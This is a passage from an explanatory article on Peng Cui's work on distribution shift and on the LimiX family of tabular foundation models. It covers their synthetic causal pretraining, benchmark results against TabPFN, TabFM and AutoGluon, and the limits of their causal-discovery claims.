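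The problem matters especially in medicine, where datasets are often small. *Stable Cox regression for survival analysis under distribution shifts* (2024), by Fan, Cui and colleagues, combines the weights with the Cox model, which estimates how each feature raises or lowers a patient's risk over time. The team reported that the method predicted well on independent groups of patients, using both clinical and molecular data.

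A more basic objection is that ordinary training may do just as well. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared many specialised methods under the same conditions and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched them. The comparison did not include StableNet, which came later. Their ordinarily trained network scored between 85% and 86% on PACS, slightly above StableNet, but it was a ResNet-50, which is larger than StableNet's ResNet-18.

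Cui's group replied in part by questioning the benchmarks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023), by Yu, Cui and colleagues, argued that information about the test data can leak in through pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and through choosing settings by their test results. The pretraining concern also applies to StableNet, whose PACS and VLCS tests started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. In 2017 Shen and colleagues had left such networks out of their comparison because the networks' pretraining data already included almost every context.

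Training on much broader data does not fully remove the problem. Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested multimodal models, which handle both images and text, in a paper first released in 2024. The models performed poorly on unfamiliar material such as medical and molecular images. Showing them a few examples helped, but less reliably when the examples differed from the test data. Those models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

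Cui's own work on tabular data revealed the most serious limitation. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023) studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. It found that Y|X shifts, in which the relation between inputs and outcome changes, were the most common. For example, two people with the same age, education and job may earn different amounts in different places.

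Sample reweighting cannot correct for this, because it changes the weight of each combination of features but not its outcome. If people in a new region earn less for the same work, a model trained elsewhere will overestimate their incomes no matter how carefully its features are balanced. Correcting the error requires data from the new region or more features that explain the difference.

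## LimiX: large models for structured data, and his present role

Cui's newest line of work is LimiX, a family of models for structured data, which is data arranged in rows and columns, such as sensor logs, patient records or accounts. The company Stable AI, where he is chief scientist, leads its development. He also still has his post at Tsinghua. The project's technical reports list Cui and Xingxuan Zhang, the first author of the StableNet paper, as its two leaders. Press coverage of the latest model's launch in September 2026 did not mention the company's founders or investors.

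Most companies train a separate model for every table, usually with a program such as XGBoost or CatBoost that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. LimiX is a tabular foundation model, a single pretrained model that makes predictions on new tables without further training. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022, established this approach. TabPFN is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on many synthetic tables. A user gives it rows with known answers, and it predicts the answers for the remaining rows.

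### How LimiX works

The first technical report, *LimiX* (2025), describes pretraining that uses only artificial data. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Give random values to the variables that have no causes, and calculate the others from their causes plus some noise. Each arrow has its own random function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree.
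2. Keep some of the variables as the columns of a table and choose one of them as the outcome.
3. Split the rows into context rows, which stay complete, and query rows, in which 10% to 40% of the cells are hidden.
4. Train the model to predict each hidden cell from the visible cells in its row and from the context rows.

The columns have no meaning, so the model can learn only how columns of numbers tend to depend on one another.

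It does this through attention, in which the model learns how much each cell should draw on others. For example, attention within a row relates a patient's blood pressure to the same patient's age, while attention within a column relates it to other patients' blood pressure. LimiX-16M, the larger of the first two models, has 16 million parameters in 12 blocks, each with two passes of attention within rows and one within columns.

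To make a prediction, a user supplies rows with known outcomes as context and a new row whose outcome is blank. The model treats the blank as one more hidden cell. It can also fill in missing values this way, and generate new rows by repeatedly hiding and refilling cells.

TabPFN is trained to predict one designated outcome column per table, so it learns p(y | x, D), the probability of outcome y given the other columns x and the context D. LimiX is trained to predict hidden cells in any column, and the aim is to learn p(x, y | D), the joint distribution of all the columns. The 2025 report proves, under mild assumptions, that the predictions for every set of *k* hidden columns together determine this joint distribution.

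The difference is smaller in practice than in the formulas, since TabPFN-v2 can also generate a table by treating each column in turn as the outcome. LimiX-16M generated better tables on all five datasets in the team's test. On the wine dataset, XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.912 when trained on LimiX-16M's artificial rows, 0.670 on TabPFN-v2's, and 0.996 on real ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

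### The first results

The team compared LimiX with tuned tree models, 22 neural networks, three other tabular foundation models and AutoGluon, a program that tries many models and combines the best. The table gives the average AUC on six collections of classification datasets.

| Collection | LimiX-16M | LimiX-2M | TabPFN-v2 | AutoGluon | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCCO | 0.871 | 0.858 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.834 |
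| TALENT | 0.903 | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| OpenML-CC18 | 0.939 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.929 |
| PFN | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| TabZilla | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.929 |
| TabArena | 0.849 | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.838 |

LimiX-16M came first in all six collections. Its lead over the best rival was largest on BCCO, at 0.024, and smallest on TabArena, at 0.005. The team built BCCO from public datasets chosen to vary in size, column type and amount of missing data. Other groups built the other five.

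The first LimiX later did worse on TabArena's public leaderboard, where it rated slightly below CatBoost with default settings and well below AutoGluon. This is probably partly because the team had given AutoGluon ten minutes per dataset, compared with four hours on the leaderboard, and had left out datasets with more than 50,000 training rows.

### LimiX-2M

LimiX-2M has only two million parameters. In *LimiX-2M*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML with Cui as corresponding author, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the waste in earlier models to how they represent numbers. TabPFN-v2 turns each number into a vector of 192 entries by multiplying it by a fixed list of weights, so all the vectors lie along a single line, however long they are. When the team compressed the inputs to every part of TabPFN-v2 to 50 dimensions, its AUC fell only from 0.918 to 0.914.

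LimiX-2M instead measures how close each number is to several reference points, using the bell curve exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²). With reference points *c* at 0, 1 and 2 and a width *σ* of 1, the number 1 becomes (0.61, 1, 0.61) and the number 2 becomes (0.14, 0.61, 1). These vectors no longer lie on a line, so the first layers can more easily treat low, medium and high values differently.

The second change was to the order of attention. Earlier models compared columns first, before they had any information about what was normal in each column. LimiX-2M applies attention down the columns first, then across the rows. It outperformed TabPFN-v2 (seven million parameters) and TabICL (27 million) on most benchmarks.

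### LimiX-2 and its rivals

LimiX-2, which has about 400 million parameters, followed in September 2026. Its developers call it a "contextual mechanism network", but its training task is unchanged from 2025. The main changes are its size, a wider variety of synthetic tables, and separate processing for the outcome and the other columns.

张 reported Elo ratings of 1935 on TabArena, 1432 on BCCO and 1506 on TALENT, each the highest on its benchmark. Elo, a system from chess, turns head-to-head results into a single rating. A model that leads another by *d* points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). The LimiX Team's technical report, *LimiX-2* (2026), gives slightly higher ratings, shown here with those of some rivals.

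| Model | TabArena | TALENT | BCCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | 1963 | 1510 | 1439 |
| TabFM (Google) | 1772 | 1471 | 1368 |
| Mitra-v2 (Amazon) | 1768 | 1269 | 1238 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 1746 | 1393 | 1343 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, four hours | 1737 | 1438 | 1375 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1364 | 1295 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1357 | 1094 | 1139 |
| First LimiX | 1344 | 1228 | 1230 |

The team took the rivals' TabArena results from the published leaderboard and ran LimiX-2 through the benchmark's official procedure. TabFM+, a variant of Google's model, came second with a score of 1816, 147 points behind LimiX-2. A gap of that size implies that LimiX-2 should beat TabFM+ about 70% of the time, and it did so 68.6% of the time. The results were closer on TALENT, where TabFM led LimiX-2 by one point on problems with more than two classes.

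A model's TabArena rating depends on which other models are in the comparison. When the team added smaller versions of LimiX-2, the full model's rating rose to 2069. The smallest version, with 12.5 million parameters, was rated 1823, far above the first LimiX, which was slightly larger. Even allowing for the different comparison, more than half of the improvement since 2025 seems to have come from better training data or design. The report does not separate the effects of the two.

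This approach is no longer unusual. *Introducing TabFM* (Kong and Das, 2026) describes a Google model that also learns entirely from synthetic tables based on causal graphs and alternates attention between rows and columns. TabFM then compresses each row into one vector, so large tables take less computation to process, while LimiX-2 keeps a vector for every cell. TabFM is about four times the size of LimiX-2 and is available inside BigQuery, Google's data service, so many companies can use it where their data already are. Amazon's Mitra-v2 also trains only on synthetic data, according to the *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

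### What carries over from stable learning

The clearest link between LimiX and Cui's earlier work is its contributors. Besides Zhang, those on the first version included Renzhe Xu, Yue He, Jiashuo Liu, Han Yu and Shaohua Fan, who had all worked with Cui on distribution shift. The interest in causality also carries over, but sample reweighting does not. An optional step in LimiX selects context rows by their relevance to the case at hand, favouring similar rows rather than trying to make the features independent.

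The team tested the first LimiX under distribution shift on ten datasets from TableShift, in which the test cases come from a different setting than the training data. The figures are average AUC.

| Model | Same setting | New setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-16M | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.042 |
| TabICL | 0.847 | 0.799 | 0.048 |
| AutoGluon | 0.842 | 0.797 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.841 | 0.797 | 0.044 |
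| XGBoost | 0.830 | 0.783 | 0.047 |

LimiX was the most accurate in the new settings, but its accuracy fell almost as much as that of the other models. The 2025 report suggests that causal training data and the masking task explain its advantage, but includes no experiment that isolates either. TabPFN-v2 was also trained on synthetic causal data. The LimiX-2 report does not repeat the test.

Like sample reweighting, LimiX cannot correct a Y|X shift if all its context rows come from the old setting. But if a hospital has a few dozen recent cases with known outcomes, it can add them to the context without retraining the model. The old cases may still outweigh the new ones.

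### Does LimiX find causes?

Training on causal graphs does not by itself enable a model to identify causes in real data. If two columns have a linear relation and normally distributed noise, a graph in which the first causes the second can produce exactly the same data as one in which the second causes the first. A model can then predict every hidden cell as well as possible without any information about which column is the cause, and its training does not favour either direction.

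The LimiX-2 team tested a weaker ability: finding which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, in either direction. The team treated each variable in turn as the outcome, measured the model's attention from the outcome to every other variable, and kept the strongest links. The F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method found.

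| Dataset | LimiX-2 | Best dedicated method |
|---|---|---|
| Sachs (protein signalling) | 0.714 | 0.640 (PC and GES) |
| UF (food production) | 0.862 | 0.604 (GES) |
| CausalChamber (a light tunnel) | 0.701 | 0.667 (LiNGAM) |

The result on UF is impressive, but the others are close. On Sachs, the published scores imply that LimiX-2 found ten correct links and made eight errors, while PC found eight and made nine errors. On CausalChamber, LiNGAM made 21 errors and LimiX-2 made 23, although LiNGAM's F1 was lower. LimiX-2 also had the highest F1 on three further datasets with discrete variables.

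Good prediction could explain much of this success. The most useful columns for predicting a variable are generally its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. A model that concentrates on useful columns will therefore find many of the right links even if it cannot tell a cause from an effect. The comparison with other foundation models is also uneven. TabFM scored only 0.429 on Sachs, but it processes columns in groups, so the team had to divide each group's attention equally among its columns.

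### Industrial uses and the move to decisions

Stable AI offers LimiX for tuning production processes, predicting equipment failures, forecasting electricity use, saving energy and researching materials. 张 reported that by the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, the previous version of LimiX had been tested in more than 3,800 scenarios and the company had strategic partnerships with more than 60 customers. Phoenix Finance (凤凰网财经, 2026), in *中国团队发布LimiX-2，结构化数据基础模型登顶国际榜单*, gave different figures of 800 public datasets and more than 60 real-world deployments. A partnership is not necessarily a deployment, and neither report named a customer or gave a measured saving.

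The first models came out with the 2025 report under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use. According to Stable AI's *LimiX-2M* model page, that model's code is still under Apache 2.0, but its trained parameters are free only for academic research, and businesses need the company's permission to use them.

At the launch of LimiX-2, Cui said the team would keep improving the model's understanding of causal relations among variables and help AI move faster "from prediction to decision" (从预测走向决策). That is a change of emphasis from his 2022 article with Athey, which was mainly about prediction.

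Guiding a decision is harder for a model than making a prediction. A model can predict that a machine will fail from a vibration that usually comes first, whatever the cause. But an engineer choosing a furnace temperature needs to know what will happen if the temperature changes, and past data may mislead if operators raised it only when the raw material was poor. The direct test would be to change a setting and compare the result with the model's forecast. The LimiX-2 report has no such test, though the light tunnel in its causal benchmark would suit one because experimenters can adjust the tunnel's settings.
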